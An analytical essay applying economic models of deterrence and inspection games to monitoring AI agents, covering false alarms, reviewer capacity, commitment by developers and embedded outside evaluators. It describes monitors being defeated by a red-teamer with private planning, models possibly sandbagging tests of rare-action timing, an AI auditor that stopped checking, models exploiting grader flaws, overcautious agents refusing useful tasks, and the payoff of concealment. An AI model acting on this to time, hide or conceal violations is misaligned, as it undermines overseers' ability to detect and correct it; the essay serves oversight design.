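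The tests may also understate detection, because a planted transcript usually gives the monitor one chance, whereas a real plan may take many steps. If a monitor flags only one harmful step in five and its misses are independent, the probability that it misses every step of a ten-step plan is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. The misses would not be independent if the monitor tended to miss that kind of plan, and a flag on the tenth step might come too late.

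A real system also has to plan, and today it has to do much of its planning in writing. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing its monitors, acting in place of a misbehaving model, and defeated them with modest effort. But the monitors did not see the researcher's notes and brainstorming, and METR judged that they would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had. METR concluded that defeating the monitors would be very hard for the models of the time, because the most advanced ones relied on natural-language reasoning for hard tasks and monitors can read that reasoning. The exercise thus suggests that the monitors work well only when the attacker cannot plan privately.

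Choosing a good moment to misbehave takes skill, and METR found agents noticeably weaker at stealth and at modeling adversaries than at engineering. Anthropic has tried to measure a similar skill by testing whether a model can time rare harmful actions well. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, it wasn't sure it had drawn out the model's full ability, which made it less confident in the result. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, recommended assuming that future models would have the skill, because a model that aimed to misbehave later would have a reason to fail the test.

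### Would Anthropic's methods reveal a higher risk?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) draws on evidence of this kind to rate the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from "very low" in the previous edition. It argues, in part, that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also argues that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe from misalignment that Anthropic already knows about or that appears only in certain contexts. It considers them only "somewhat likely" to do so if the misalignment is both unknown and pervasive. The report acknowledges that models' covert capabilities and their awareness of being tested may both be greater than Anthropic believes.

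METR reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low as their best guess, but mainly because the models had limited abilities rather than because of the safeguards or alignment training. They thought Anthropic's report was far from adequate to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

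The doubt about the methods matters more than the agreement on the rating, because a good result is reassuring only if the assessment would probably have come out differently had the risk been high. Suppose, using invented percentages, that an assessment gives a rating of "low" 95 percent of the time when the risk is low and 80 percent of the time when it is high. Someone who initially thought low and high risk equally likely should be only 54 percent confident that the risk is low after seeing a "low" rating.

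Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight. They based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not have the employee-like access that Anthropic has since given METR staff. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

If the risk is low mainly because these systems have limited abilities, then fear of detection is not what restrains them now, and monitoring will have to improve as their abilities grow to keep the risk from rising.

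## What do false alarms and limited human review do to deterrence?

A developer can make a monitor catch more violations by having it flag anything slightly suspicious, but it will then flag more innocent actions too. If the overseer penalizes every flagged action, good behavior becomes less rewarding. If people instead check every flag before anyone is penalized, they may run out of time. At a false alarm rate of 1 percent, the shortage of review time can weaken deterrence far more than the wrongful penalties would.

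### Why wrongful penalties weaken deterrence

Let *t* be the probability that the overseer penalizes an actor that broke the rule, and *f* the probability that it penalizes one that did not. (These letters had other meanings in the previous section.) Complying now costs the actor *fS* on average. With late detection, breaking the rule is worth *g* − *tS*, so deterrence needs

(*t* − *f*)*S* ≥ *g*.

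If the overseer stops the act whenever it penalizes the actor, the actor keeps the gain only with probability 1 − *t*. Breaking the rule is then worth (1 − *t*)*g* − *tS*, and deterrence needs

(*t* − *f*)*S* ≥ (1 − *t*)*g*.

When *f* is zero, these conditions reduce to the earlier ones for late and timely detection. When *f* equals *t*, those who comply are as likely to be penalized as those who don't, so a penalty of any size gives no incentive to comply.

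Garoupa and Rizzolli (2012), in *Wrongful Convictions Do Lower Deterrence*, credit Harris (1970) with adding wrongful convictions to Becker's model and Png (1986) with showing that convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty weaken deterrence equally. In Garoupa and Rizzolli's example, a court fines half of all offenders $50, which deters anyone who would gain less than $25. If it also fines a tenth of innocent people, complying costs $5 on average, and the court deters only those who would gain less than $20.

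Polinsky and Shavell point out that when fines have no ceiling, an authority can make up for missing the guilty or penalizing the innocent by raising the fine. An overseer whose penalty is already at its ceiling has to catch more of the guilty or penalize fewer of the innocent.

Trying to do the former can cost a great deal of the latter. Compare two monitors whose flags lead straight to a penalty:

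| Monitor | Guilty penalized (*t*) | Innocent penalized (*f*) | Largest gain deterred, late detection | Largest gain deterred, detection in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 90% | 1% | 0.89*S* | 8.9*S* |
| Oversensitive | 99% | 50% | 0.49*S* | 49*S* |

When detection is late, the penalty is the only deterrent, and the oversensitive monitor halves its effect by also penalizing innocent actors. The actor mainly stands to lose the gain if detection comes in time, and an innocent actor never had that gain. The oversensitive monitor then cuts the chance of keeping the gain from 10 percent to 1 percent, which outweighs the 45 percent fall in *t* − *f*.

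Png's result that the two errors do equal damage therefore holds only when offenders keep their gains. When detection comes in time, an extra percentage point of *t* lowers the offender's expected gain and raises the expected penalty, while an extra point of *f* lowers the value of complying by only 1 percent of *S*. If the penalty is a tenth of the gain, one more point of timely detection offsets eleven more points of wrongful penalties.

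Few developers would accept a monitor that penalized half of all honest work. But an overseer can pause an action on weak evidence and penalize the actor only on strong evidence. If it pauses 99 percent of violations but penalizes 90 percent of the guilty and 1 percent of the innocent, it deters violations that would gain the actor up to 89*S*, more than either monitor in the table. This assumes that an innocent actor loses nothing when its work is paused. If an actor loses something it values whenever its work stops, the pause is itself a penalty, and pausing honest work weakens deterrence just as penalizing it does.

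### Does it matter what the overseer gets wrong?

Lando (2004), in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, objected that Png's result applies to only one kind of mistake. A speed camera can misjudge how fast a car was going, or the police can misread the license plate and fine the wrong driver. Misjudging speed makes driving slowly less worthwhile. But a driver can receive someone else's ticket whether or not they speed, so that risk gives them no reason to speed.

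Garoupa and Rizzolli reply that whenever a court convicts the wrong person, the real offender goes free. In their example, the chance of convicting the real offender falls from 50 to 40 percent, and the largest gain deterred is again $20. Lando had considered a similar effect and expected it to be small. Even if there were one wrongful conviction for every ten offenses, and correcting one led police to the real offender 30 percent of the time, eliminating them all would raise the chance of punishment by only 3 percentage points. The estimates differ because Garoupa and Rizzolli assume each wrongful conviction frees someone the court would otherwise have convicted, whereas Lando assumes most of those offenders would have escaped anyway.

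A limit on penalties also means that a second sanction may matter little to someone who cannot pay it, as Lando mentions in a footnote. Similarly, a developer can delete an AI system only once. Suppose breaking a rule carries a 50 percent chance of deletion, and the system also has a 10 percent chance of being deleted for something another agent did. Breaking the rule then raises its total risk from 10 to 55 percent, an increase of 45 percentage points instead of 50. If the risk from other agents' conduct is 80 percent, breaking the rule adds only 10 points. Penalizing every copy of a model for what one copy did could therefore leave each copy with little reason to follow the rules.

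Mistakes about the act can also make people too careful. A driver who distrusts the camera may drive well below the limit. Lando cites work by Craswell and Calfee finding that this overcaution is the more likely result when measurement error is moderate. Polinsky and Shavell add that wrongful convictions discourage people from taking part in an activity at all. An AI agent that faced penalties for suspicious-looking but legitimate work might refuse useful tasks, and this would not show up as a failure of deterrence.

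### An experiment with thieves and wrongful fines

*Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (Rizzolli and Stanca, 2012) tested both kinds of error with students in Milan. Each student started with €10 and could take another €10 from an anonymous partner. Thieves kept the money even if caught, but then paid a €10 fine, so this was late detection.

When every thief and nobody else paid the fine, stealing earned nothing, yet 29 percent of the 48 students stole. When only half of the thieves paid it, 81 percent stole. When every thief and half of the honest students paid it, 87 percent stole.

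Each of those students made decisions under all the conditions. In a second study, 144 students each faced only one condition, and the gap in theft rates between the two kinds of error was wider. When half of the thieves escaped punishment, 75 percent of students stole, compared with 92 percent when half of the honest students were punished.

Dislike of risk seems to explain the gap. A wrongly fined student went from €10 to nothing, while a thief who escaped went from €10 to €20, and people who dislike risk mind losing €10 more than they value gaining it. When Rizzolli and Stanca changed the starting sums to remove this difference, wrongful fines no longer encouraged theft more than letting thieves escape did. They found no sign that students were reacting to the injustice itself. Wrongful penalties would therefore probably weaken deterrence more in AI systems trained to dislike risk than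 in risk-neutral ones.

### Ten violations in a million actions

Suppose AI agents take a million actions, ten of which are violations, and a monitor has a false alarm rate of 1 percent. The monitor would flag about 10,000 innocent actions along with nine or ten violations, so only about one flag in a thousand would be correct. If we assume ten minutes per flag, one person would need about 1,670 hours, or some 42 working weeks, to review them all.

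If people clear the innocent before anyone is penalized, *f* falls almost to zero. But if they cannot get through all the flags, *t* falls as well, and a more sensitive monitor can end up catching fewer violations. Suppose reviewers have time for 1,000 flags, choose them at random and never make a mistake:

| Monitor | Violations flagged | False alarm rate | Total flags | Flags reviewed | Violations caught | Largest gain deterred, detection in time |
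|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 90% | 0.1% | 1,009 | 99% | 89% | 8.3*S* |
| Broad | 99% | 1% | 10,010 | 10% | 10% | 0.11*S* |

The broad monitor flags more violations, but reviewers never see most of them. Without reviewers, a false alarm rate of 1 percent would have reduced *t* − *f* by only one percentage point.

Reviewing the most suspicious flags first would help if the monitor ranks real violations near the top. Overseers can also concentrate their reviews on one group of agents. Polinsky and Shavell cite Lando and Shavell's suggestion that a tax authority might do better to audit only people whose surnames begin with certain letters than to audit everyone rarely. If the broad monitor's 10,010 flags came evenly from ten groups of agents, reviewers could check almost every flag from one group and deter gains of about 90*S* there, instead of 0.11*S* everywhere. This would work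 only if the agents in that group knew they were being watched, and an agent able to move to another group could avoid the reviews.

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) studies a similar shortage of human review, in which AI selects social benefit applications for people to audit. Under one simplifying assumption, an authority that sees the applications before deciding how often to audit each type does no better than one that commits to its audit rates in advance.

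The rarity of real violations may be a reason to penalize an agent only if it is probably guilty, but this rule can weaken deterrence. Chen and Sigstad (2022), in *Machine Learning and Deterrence*, proved that convicting whenever predicted guilt passes a threshold is the best way to avoid errors, but also showed that it can destroy the incentive to obey the law.

Predicted guilt depends partly on how often similar agents offend. If one action in 100,000 is a violation, an overseer that penalizes only when guilt is more likely than not needs evidence about 100,000 times as likely to come from a guilty agent as from an innocent one. Agents of a type that rarely offends could therefore break the rule with little risk of a penalty. In a group where 95 percent offend, the same overseer would penalize agents even when the evidence mildly favored innocence, so they would gain little by complying.

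As a remedy, Chen and Sigstad propose judging only how strongly the evidence points to guilt and ignoring how often similar people offend. This produces more errors but makes the penalty depend on what the actor did. *Deterrence vs Judicial Error* likewise argues that the standard of proof that gives people the strongest incentives need not be the one that minimizes errors.

False alarms also weaken the reputational penalties that Fluet and Mungan described. Mungan (2017) notes in *Wrongful Convictions, Deterrence, and Stigma Dilution* that frequent wrongful convictions make a criminal record less meaningful. If only one flag in a thousand is real, an unreviewed flag on an agent's record gives a developer little reason to distrust the agent.

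### When more monitoring only creates more work

An offender that is caught may change its method and start again. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a regulator that commits to a detection technology and a firm that can profit from harmful conduct. After the regulator detects and sanctions the conduct, the firm can pay to redesign it, and the regulator must then detect the new version.

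Because sanctions are limited, the game can settle into three patterns. The firm may comply from the start, do harm until the regulator recognizes it and then stop, or keep redesigning. AI monitoring can move the firm from constant redesign to stopping when caught, but only if the regulator's investment exceeds a threshold. Below it, the regulator may handle more cases without reducing the total harm.

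In a simplified example with invented numbers, the conduct earns the firm $10,000 a month until the regulator recognizes it, the sanction is $20,000, and a redesign costs $30,000. The firm starts if it expects to earn more than $20,000 before the regulator catches it. It redesigns if it expects the new version to earn more than $50,000, the combined cost of the redesign and the next sanction.

| Average time to recognize each version | What the firm does | Sanctions | Duration of harm |
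|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months | Keeps redesigning | 1.2 a year | Permanent |
| 6 months | Keeps redesigning | 2 a year | Permanent |
| 4 months | Stops when caught | 1 in total | 4 months |
| 1.5 months | Complies | None | None |

Cutting the time from ten months to six gives the regulator two-thirds more cases but does not reduce the harm, because a new version replaces each one the regulator stops. Cutting the time to four months ends the harm after a single case.

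If the firm can also use AI to make redesign cheaper, the regulator has to recognize new versions sooner. In the example, if a redesign costs only $10,000, the regulator has to recognize each version within three months instead of five to stop the cycle. The cost of redesign matters most when penalties are small. With a redesign cost of $30,000 and no sanction, the firm would always start, but it would still give up after the first case if the regulator recognized new versions within three months. A capable AI system might be able to change its method at almost no cost, and then neither the penalty nor the cost of redesign would stop it.

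Jin and colleagues find that when the people who must review the AI's flags have no time to spare, the false alarm rate matters as much as how intensively the regulator looks. In the example, if a backlog of false alarms increased the time to recognize each version from four months to six, the firm would go back to redesigning.

*Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI*, a related law article, distinguishes detecting conduct from recognizing it as a new form of a known harm. It argues that effective enforcement depends on how quickly agencies learn new patterns, and that the same cycle of new patterns occurs with phishing, robocalls and investment scams. A developer faces much the same problem when it fixes one flaw in an automatic grader and its model then exploits another.

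### What each further point of detection costs

In *Enforcement Costs and the Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines*, Polinsky and Shavell (1990) distinguish the fixed cost of maintaining a given chance of detection, such as testing a lake's water, from variable costs that rise with the number of offenders, such as prosecuting polluters. They assume that each extra dollar of fixed spending raises the chance of detection by less than the last.

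Suppose an overseer can add layers of monitoring that each cost $1 million, catch half of the violations the earlier layers missed, and flag 1 percent of innocent actions. Also suppose the layers make mistakes independently, and reviewers clear every false alarm in time.

| Layers | Violations caught | Cost per percentage point gained from the last layer | False alarms per million innocent actions | Largest gain deterred, detection in time |
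|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $20,000 | 10,000 | 1*S* |
| 2 | 75% | $40,000 | 19,900 | 3*S* |
| 4 | 93.8% | $160,000 | 39,400 | 15*S* |
| 7 | 99.2% | $1.28 million | 67,900 | 127*S* |

The seventh layer adds only 1/64 as much detection as the first. Yet each layer roughly doubles the largest gain the overseer can deter, because it halves the actor's chance of success. With late detection, seven layers would deter gains only up to 0.99*S, so the later layers would add almost nothing. Real layers would probably do worse than those in the table, since monitors built in similar ways tend to miss the same violations.

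False alarms also take up reviewers' time. In Polinsky and Shavell's 1990 model, authorities never accuse the innocent, so deterring more people reduces the variable costs of enforcement. But the number of false alarms depends on the amount of honest activity, so reviewers would still have to check them even if every agent obeyed the rules.

Polinsky and Shavell show that catching everyone might not be worthwhile even if raising the chance of detection cost nothing, because the authority would have to pay to penalize more people. Their later survey adds that errors could justify either more or less spending on detection, because the authority needs to catch more offenders to deter as much, but each dollar spent deters less.

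Automatic checks can be cheaper than audits, according to the American tax figures in the 1990 article. In 1981, a program that compared tax returns with payers' records cost $54 million and brought in $530 million, or about 10 cents per dollar recovered. Audits cost 20 to 35 cents per dollar recovered for most kinds of taxpayer.

Human authorities can pass some of these costs on to offenders. If an act does $10,000 of harm, half of offenders escape, and imposing a fine costs $3,000, Polinsky and Shavell would set the fine at $23,000, which is twice the harm plus the cost of imposing the fine. An AI system without assets cannot pay any of such a fine, so its overseer bears the whole cost of catching it.

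## Will overseers keep checking once misbehaviour becomes rare?

When deterrence works, checks find little, and whoever pays for them has a reason to cut back. Agents that notice the cut can start breaking the rules again. An overseer is more likely to keep checking if it has committed to doing so in a way that is hard to reverse, for example through a protected budget or an outside evaluator who would report a cut.

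### The inspection game

Economists study this problem with the inspection game, in which an overseer decides whether to check and an actor decides whether to offend. Neither knows the other's choice, and neither can commit in advance. Let *c* now be the cost of a check and *v* the value to the overseer of catching an offense. Assume that a check always exposes an offense, so *p* is the chance of a check. Assume also that detection is late, so a caught offender keeps *g* and incurs *S*.

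Suppose *S* is larger than *g*, and *v* is larger than *c*. If the overseer always checked, the actor would never offend, and the overseer could save money by stopping. If it never checked, the actor would always offend, and checking would be worthwhile again. The only stable outcome is a mixed equilibrium, in which each side acts at random, with probabilities that leave the other nothing to gain by changing. The actor breaks even on an offense when *g* = *pS*, so the overseer checks with probability *g*/*S*. The overseer breaks even on a check when the chance of an offense times *v* equals *c*, so the actor offends with probability *c*/*v*.

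If detection comes in time, the overseer checks with probability *g*/(*g* + *S*), and the actor still offends with probability *c*/*v*. In this invented example the gain is $100, a check costs $10 and a catch is worth $100:

| Penalty | Chance of a check, late detection | Chance of an offense, late detection | Chance of a check, detection in time | Chance of an offense, detection in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
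| $400 | 25% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| $200 | 50% | 10% | 33% | 10% |
| $125 | 80% | 10% | 44% | 10% |
| $50 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 10% |
| $10 | 100% | 100% | 91% | 10% |

A smaller penalty forces the overseer to check more but does not lead to more offenses, as long as the penalty exceeds the gain from offending. Once the gain exceeds the penalty, late detection no longer deters the actor, which offends every time even though it knows the overseer will check.

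Offending never falls to zero in this game, because an overseer that expected no offenses would not pay to look for them. The rate can still be very low if catching an offense is valuable enough. If stopping an offense in time saves $1 million and a check costs $10, the overseer keeps checking until it thinks fewer than one action in 100,000 is an offense. An overseer should therefore keep looking for catastrophic acts even when they are very rare. It may stop too early if it underestimates the risk, or if whoever decides whether to check would not bear the loss.

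### Do higher penalties only reduce checking?

The political scientist George Tsebelis used this game to argue, in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (1990), that under a wide range of conditions a harsher penalty does not change how often people offend. It only makes the police enforce the law less often. In the table, raising the penalty from $125 to $400 under late detection leaves offending at 10 percent but cuts checking from 80 to 25 percent, so the share of occasions that end in an undetected offense rises from 2 to 7.5 percent.

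Tsebelis concluded that governments should change the incentives of the police. In the basic game, halving the cost of a check halves the rate of offending, while the rate of checking stays the same. An overseer whose penalties are capped can therefore still reduce offending by making checks cheaper or catches more valuable for the checker.

Other researchers have disputed the claim by modelling the game differently. Pradiptyo (2007), in *Does Punishment Matter?*, split the payoffs into their parts, rebuilt them from empirical studies and found that the severity of punishment may affect offending. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) reexamines the paradox with evolutionary game theory, in which successful strategies spread.

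A more practical reply is that the overseer may be able to commit to a checking strategy. Game theorists call it leadership when an inspector announces its strategy and binds itself to it. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) found in *Inspection games* that this idea applies naturally to inspection. An overseer bound to check slightly more often than the break-even rate deters every offense, and a harsher penalty then saves it money, as Becker argued.

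Suppose detection comes in time, the penalty is $200 and each undetected offense does $100 of harm. Without commitment, the overseer in the table spends an average of $3.33 per occasion on checks and suffers $6.67 of harm. With commitment, it spends slightly more than $3.33 and suffers no harm. It checks almost exactly as often in both cases, but without commitment it has a reason to check only because some offenses still occur.

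Commitment saves less when the penalty is small. At a penalty of $10, an uncommitted overseer already checks 91 percent of the time. It spends $9.09 on checks and suffers 91 cents of harm, so commitment can save it at most 91 cents.

A fixed rate of checking also has a drawback, because the overseer cannot cut back when few people are offending. *Commitment versus Flexibility* compares fixed and flexible enforcement for offenses whose harm the authority can undo by catching the offender, as with most property crime. Committing to investigate every case of a certain kind deters offenders but leads to excessive enforcement.

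*Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (2026) recommends treating AI oversight as a game of this kind, in which the overseer commits to a way of allocating limited audits and an adversary then responds. The best commitment can be difficult to find. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* notes that the general problem is computationally hard even with only two actors responding to the overseer.

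### What people did in the laboratory

*Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) tested Tsebelis's claim with 196 people in Leipzig. Participants first earned money in a quiz, then spent 30 rounds as either potential thieves or inspectors. A potential thief could steal from another participant, gaining 5 points while the victim lost 10. An inspector could pay 5 points to check one potential thief and earned 10 for uncovering a theft. The penalty was 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half.

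In theory, raising the penalty should have cut inspections from 83 to 20 percent and left theft at 50 percent. According to Rauhut's 2006 conference slides, it cut inspections by only about 15 percentage points, a quarter of the predicted drop, and cut theft by about 21 points. Inspectors did check less often, as Tsebelis predicted, but the higher penalty still deterred theft.

Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters because people are not fully strategic. Inspectors checked more than the theory predicted when the penalty was high and too little when it was low, and people stole less under the high penalty. An overseer with a capped penalty is in a situation closer to the low-penalty rounds, where inspectors did not check enough to make up for the weak penalty.

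People might come closer to the equilibrium with more practice. Rauhut's *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (2009) found that participants learned only slowly. AI agents and AI monitors that learned faster, or reasoned better about each other, might behave more as Tsebelis predicted, but these experiments cannot show that they would.

Paying inspectors more seems to help. *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) reports an experiment with 200 people in which larger rewards for inspectors reduced theft, as the theory predicts, but also increased inspections, which the theory does not predict. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) group Rauhut's results with an experiment by Nosenzo and colleagues on bonuses and fines, and summarize this research as showing that higher penalties reduce inspection but also deter offenders more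 than the equilibrium predicts. They also cite Luciano Andreozzi's theoretical argument that rewarding police officers can increase crime, so better pay for inspectors may not help in every setting.

### An AI auditor that stopped auditing

Agarwal and colleagues, at Princeton, applied the inspection game to training AI models. In their version, a solver model answers a question and an auditor model decides whether to have the answer examined. The solver receives extra reward for a misaligned answer, such as a persuasive but wrong one, and keeps that reward even if the auditor later catches the error. An "incentive" here means only that training makes a behavior more likely, so neither model has to think about rewards.

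Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the equilibrium is the standard one with an extra term. The auditor audits with probability *g*/*S*, where *g* is what the solver gains by misbehaving and *S* is what it loses if caught. The solver misbehaves with probability (*c* + *b*)/(*v* + *b*), where the auditor loses *c* on every audit, earns *v* for each catch, and loses a further *b* whenever it audits a good answer. Suppose the auditor earns 1 point for a catch and loses 0.1 points on every audit. If *b* is zero, the solver misbehaves 10 percent of the time. If *b* is 1 point, that rises to 55 percent, because bad answers must be much more common for auditing to be worthwhile.

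In this model, the solver can misbehave constantly even under constant auditing, so an auditor can have an excellent record of catches without deterring anything. The solver has no reason to stop if the gain from misbehaving is at least as large as the penalty, and the auditor has no reason to stop if it gains more from a catch than it loses by auditing.

The best outcome would be good answers with few audits, but that is not an equilibrium, because a solver that nobody audits would start to misbehave. Agarwal and colleagues argue that developers can still keep models near that outcome. Models adjust gradually during training, so a controller can keep changing the rewards before the solver or the auditor has fully adapted to them.

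To test this, researchers trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small open coding model, one as a solver and the other as an auditor. The solver wrote a program or declined the task. The auditor then wrote a single test that it expected the program to fail, or stayed silent. A controller chose among eight sets of rewards, favoring those that had recently produced good results.

With the adaptive method, the share of all samples on held-out tasks in which the solver submitted wrong code, which the paper calls hallucination, fell from 61.9 to 28.6 percent. Three comparison methods with fixed rewards, one of which trained only the solver, ended between 59.8 and 62.2 percent, so the adaptive method's rate was 52 percent lower than the best of them. On a separate benchmark, LiveCodeBench, the adaptive method submitted wrong code on 57 percent of tasks, compared with 84 percent for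 a model trained on simple fixed rewards.

Most of the improvement seems to have come from declining tasks. When the researchers forced the trained solver to answer everything, it failed 58 percent of the held-out tasks, including 86 percent of those it had declined, so it had chosen sensibly which ones to decline. But on LiveCodeBench it declined so often that it solved fewer tasks overall than the model trained on simple fixed rewards.

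One of the comparison runs failed in the way the inspection game predicts. Under a plausible set of fixed rewards, the auditor gradually stopped writing tests, and partway through training it was silent 99.7 percent of the time. Agarwal and colleagues say the auditor lost its incentive once correct solutions became common. The solver earned 0.1 points for wrong code that the auditor missed, the same as for declining the task, so it had no reason to decline.

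That explanation is incomplete, because the solver was still submitting wrong code in about 60 percent of held-out samples at the end of the run. The auditor's rewards may have mattered more than any rarity of errors. The auditor earned 1 point for catching a real error but lost 1 for a false alarm and 2 for an invalid test. An auditor that was bad at writing tests could therefore score higher by staying silent, and the rewards did not penalize silence about a wrong answer.

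The experiment shows that training can lead an AI auditor to stop checking while errors are still common, but not whether a capable agent would notice lax auditing and exploit it. A 7-billion-parameter model often writes wrong code because it cannot write correct code, and no penalty can deter that. Each method also had only one main training run. The researchers could run tests to identify the wrong programs, whereas an overseer of a real agent often has no comparable way to find errors.

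### When the risk changes out of sight

Overseers can save money by checking where past data suggest trouble. When New York City used its records to predict which buildings had dangerous illegal conversions, the share of inspections that led to an order to vacate rose from 13 to more than 70 percent. But an overseer gets new data only from the places it keeps checking, a problem that Che and colleagues introduce with this example.

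In their model, the world switches at random between a high-risk and a low-risk state, and agents get chances to offend only in the high-risk one. The overseer cannot see which state the world is in. Catching an offence proves the risk is high, while a run of clean checks suggests it is low. Without checks, the overseer's estimate of the risk drifts back towards the long-run average.

Suppose, using invented durations, that a new loophole appears an average of nine months after the last one closed and stays open for an average of three. A loophole is then open a quarter of the time. After many clean checks, an overseer estimates a 10 percent chance that a loophole is open and stops checking. Three months later the chance is back up to about 21 percent, although the overseer has seen nothing new. For AI systems, a new model version or a newly discovered flaw in a grader could change the risk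 in the same way.

Che and colleagues prove that an overseer who checks only when the current estimate justifies the cost does no better in the long run than one who ignores the data altogether. Data showing that the risk was well below the break-even point would save money, but this overseer eases off as soon as the estimate reaches that point and so never collects them. Reports from whistleblowers or victims can solve this problem if they are frequent enough, because they supply information even when nobody is checking.

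The best policy also accounts for what the overseer will learn from each check. When checking is neither plainly worthwhile nor plainly wasteful, the overseer keeps checking at a reduced rate through quiet periods, in case the risk has returned. Because this is more checking than the immediate benefit justifies, agents offend less, even though the overseer has not promised to keep checking. Harsher penalties then reduce offending too, contrary to Tsebelis's claim that they do not.

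The advantage disappears if agents can see the overseer's record of detections. They can then work out how worried the overseer is at each moment and offend more when it is relaxed, so all three policies produce the same losses. A developer who wants agents to believe in steady monitoring should therefore tell them that checks continue but hide the results from them.

### Ways to commit

A fixed budget is the simplest way to commit to checking. If a monitoring team has already hired its reviewers and cannot spend the money on anything else, another check costs almost nothing, so *c* is close to zero and checking stays worthwhile even when offenses are very rare. The commitment lasts only until someone sets the next budget, when a year of clean results may look like a good reason to cut funding.

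Another option is to review a fixed share of work at random. Agarwal and colleagues propose that a trusted judge examine every answer the auditor flags, plus a random share of the rest. Neither model can predict which unflagged answers the judge will review, so an auditor cannot reliably hide errors by not flagging them. The random reviews are mainly useful for keeping the auditor working. Alone, they would deter little when penalties are capped. If the judge reviews 5 percent of unflagged answers and catches every error in them, but only after the model has gained from it, the penalty has to be 20 times the gain to deter errors.

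Planted violations can also keep human reviewers checking. Agarwal and colleagues cite David Rahman's 2012 result that an organization can keep a monitor honest by occasionally arranging violations for the monitor to find. In the inspection game, if a check costs the reviewer *c* and finding any violation, real or planted, earns *v*, the reviewer keeps checking as long as at least a share *c*/*v* of cases contain one. If a check costs $10 of effort and a find earns $1,000, planting violations in 1 percent of cases is enough, even if no agent offends. The reviewer must not be able to tell planted cases from real ones.

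Counting the violations that reviewers catch is a poor substitute for checking how much they review. A team that checks 10 percent of actions when half are violations catches violations in 5 percent of actions. So does a team that checks half of all actions when 10 percent are violations. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* studies an authority that sees only the number of offenders caught. When several levels of monitoring would produce the same number, the authority can only get its agent to choose the lowest. Harsher punishment can then reduce deterrence, because it lowers the maximum monitoring the authority can obtain. The result reverses if the agent cares strongly about stopping crime.

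An outsider who can see the checking itself avoids this problem. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams (Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest of its three tiers need approval to publish.

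On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will place six people inside the company for four months, partly to examine whether models have attempted subversion during internal use and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but said the terms fell short of the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman had pledged in September.

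These evaluators mainly examine the companies' oversight and seldom watch agents minute by minute, so they add little to timely detection. They contribute to deterrence indirectly, because a company that let its monitoring lapse would risk a critical public report. That risk changes the overseer's payoffs, much as Tsebelis recommended. The pressure from a four-month assessment ends when the assessment does, unless the company renews it.

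The companies can also weaken the commitment, because they agreed to it voluntarily. They still have considerable control over what outsiders see and which risks they investigate, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. Anthropic will pay one of its evaluators, Accenture, directly, and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

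Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed (CNBC, *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). One of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

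## When does the prospect of detection lead to concealment instead of restraint?

Someone who expects an overseer to catch them can obey the rule, or break it and try harder to hide. A cap on penalties does little to discourage hiding. If being caught also means losing what they gained, they have nearly as much reason to hide as they would without the cap, and a cover-up may carry no extra penalty.

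### What hiding is worth

In Becker's model, offenders take the chance of detection as given. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, let them spend money to lower that chance and found that the highest possible fine is then not always best. Sanchirico (2006), in *Detection Avoidance*, built a broader theory on this idea, arguing that penalizing an act discourages it but also leads those who still commit it to put more effort into hiding it.

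Reducing the chance of detection by one percentage point is worth 1 percent of *S* to the actor if detection comes late, and 1 percent of *g* + *S* if it comes in time.

In an invented example, an actor stands to gain $1,000 from an act and faces a $100 penalty if detected. Each percentage point the actor takes off the chance of being detected in time to stop the act is worth $11, or $10 if there is no penalty. If detection would come too late to stop the act, each point is worth only $1, or nothing if there is no penalty. An overseer who relies on stopping acts in time therefore has to expect attempts at concealment however small the penalty is.

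Concealment can undo deterrence that looks secure. For this gain and penalty, the odds rule requires the overseer to catch 91 percent of attempts in time. If it catches 95 percent of unconcealed attempts, an open attempt loses the actor $45 on average. But if the actor can lower the chance of detection to 60 percent by spending $200 on hiding, the attempt earns an average of $140 after that expense. At that detection rate, hiding would have to cost at least $340 to restore deterrence.

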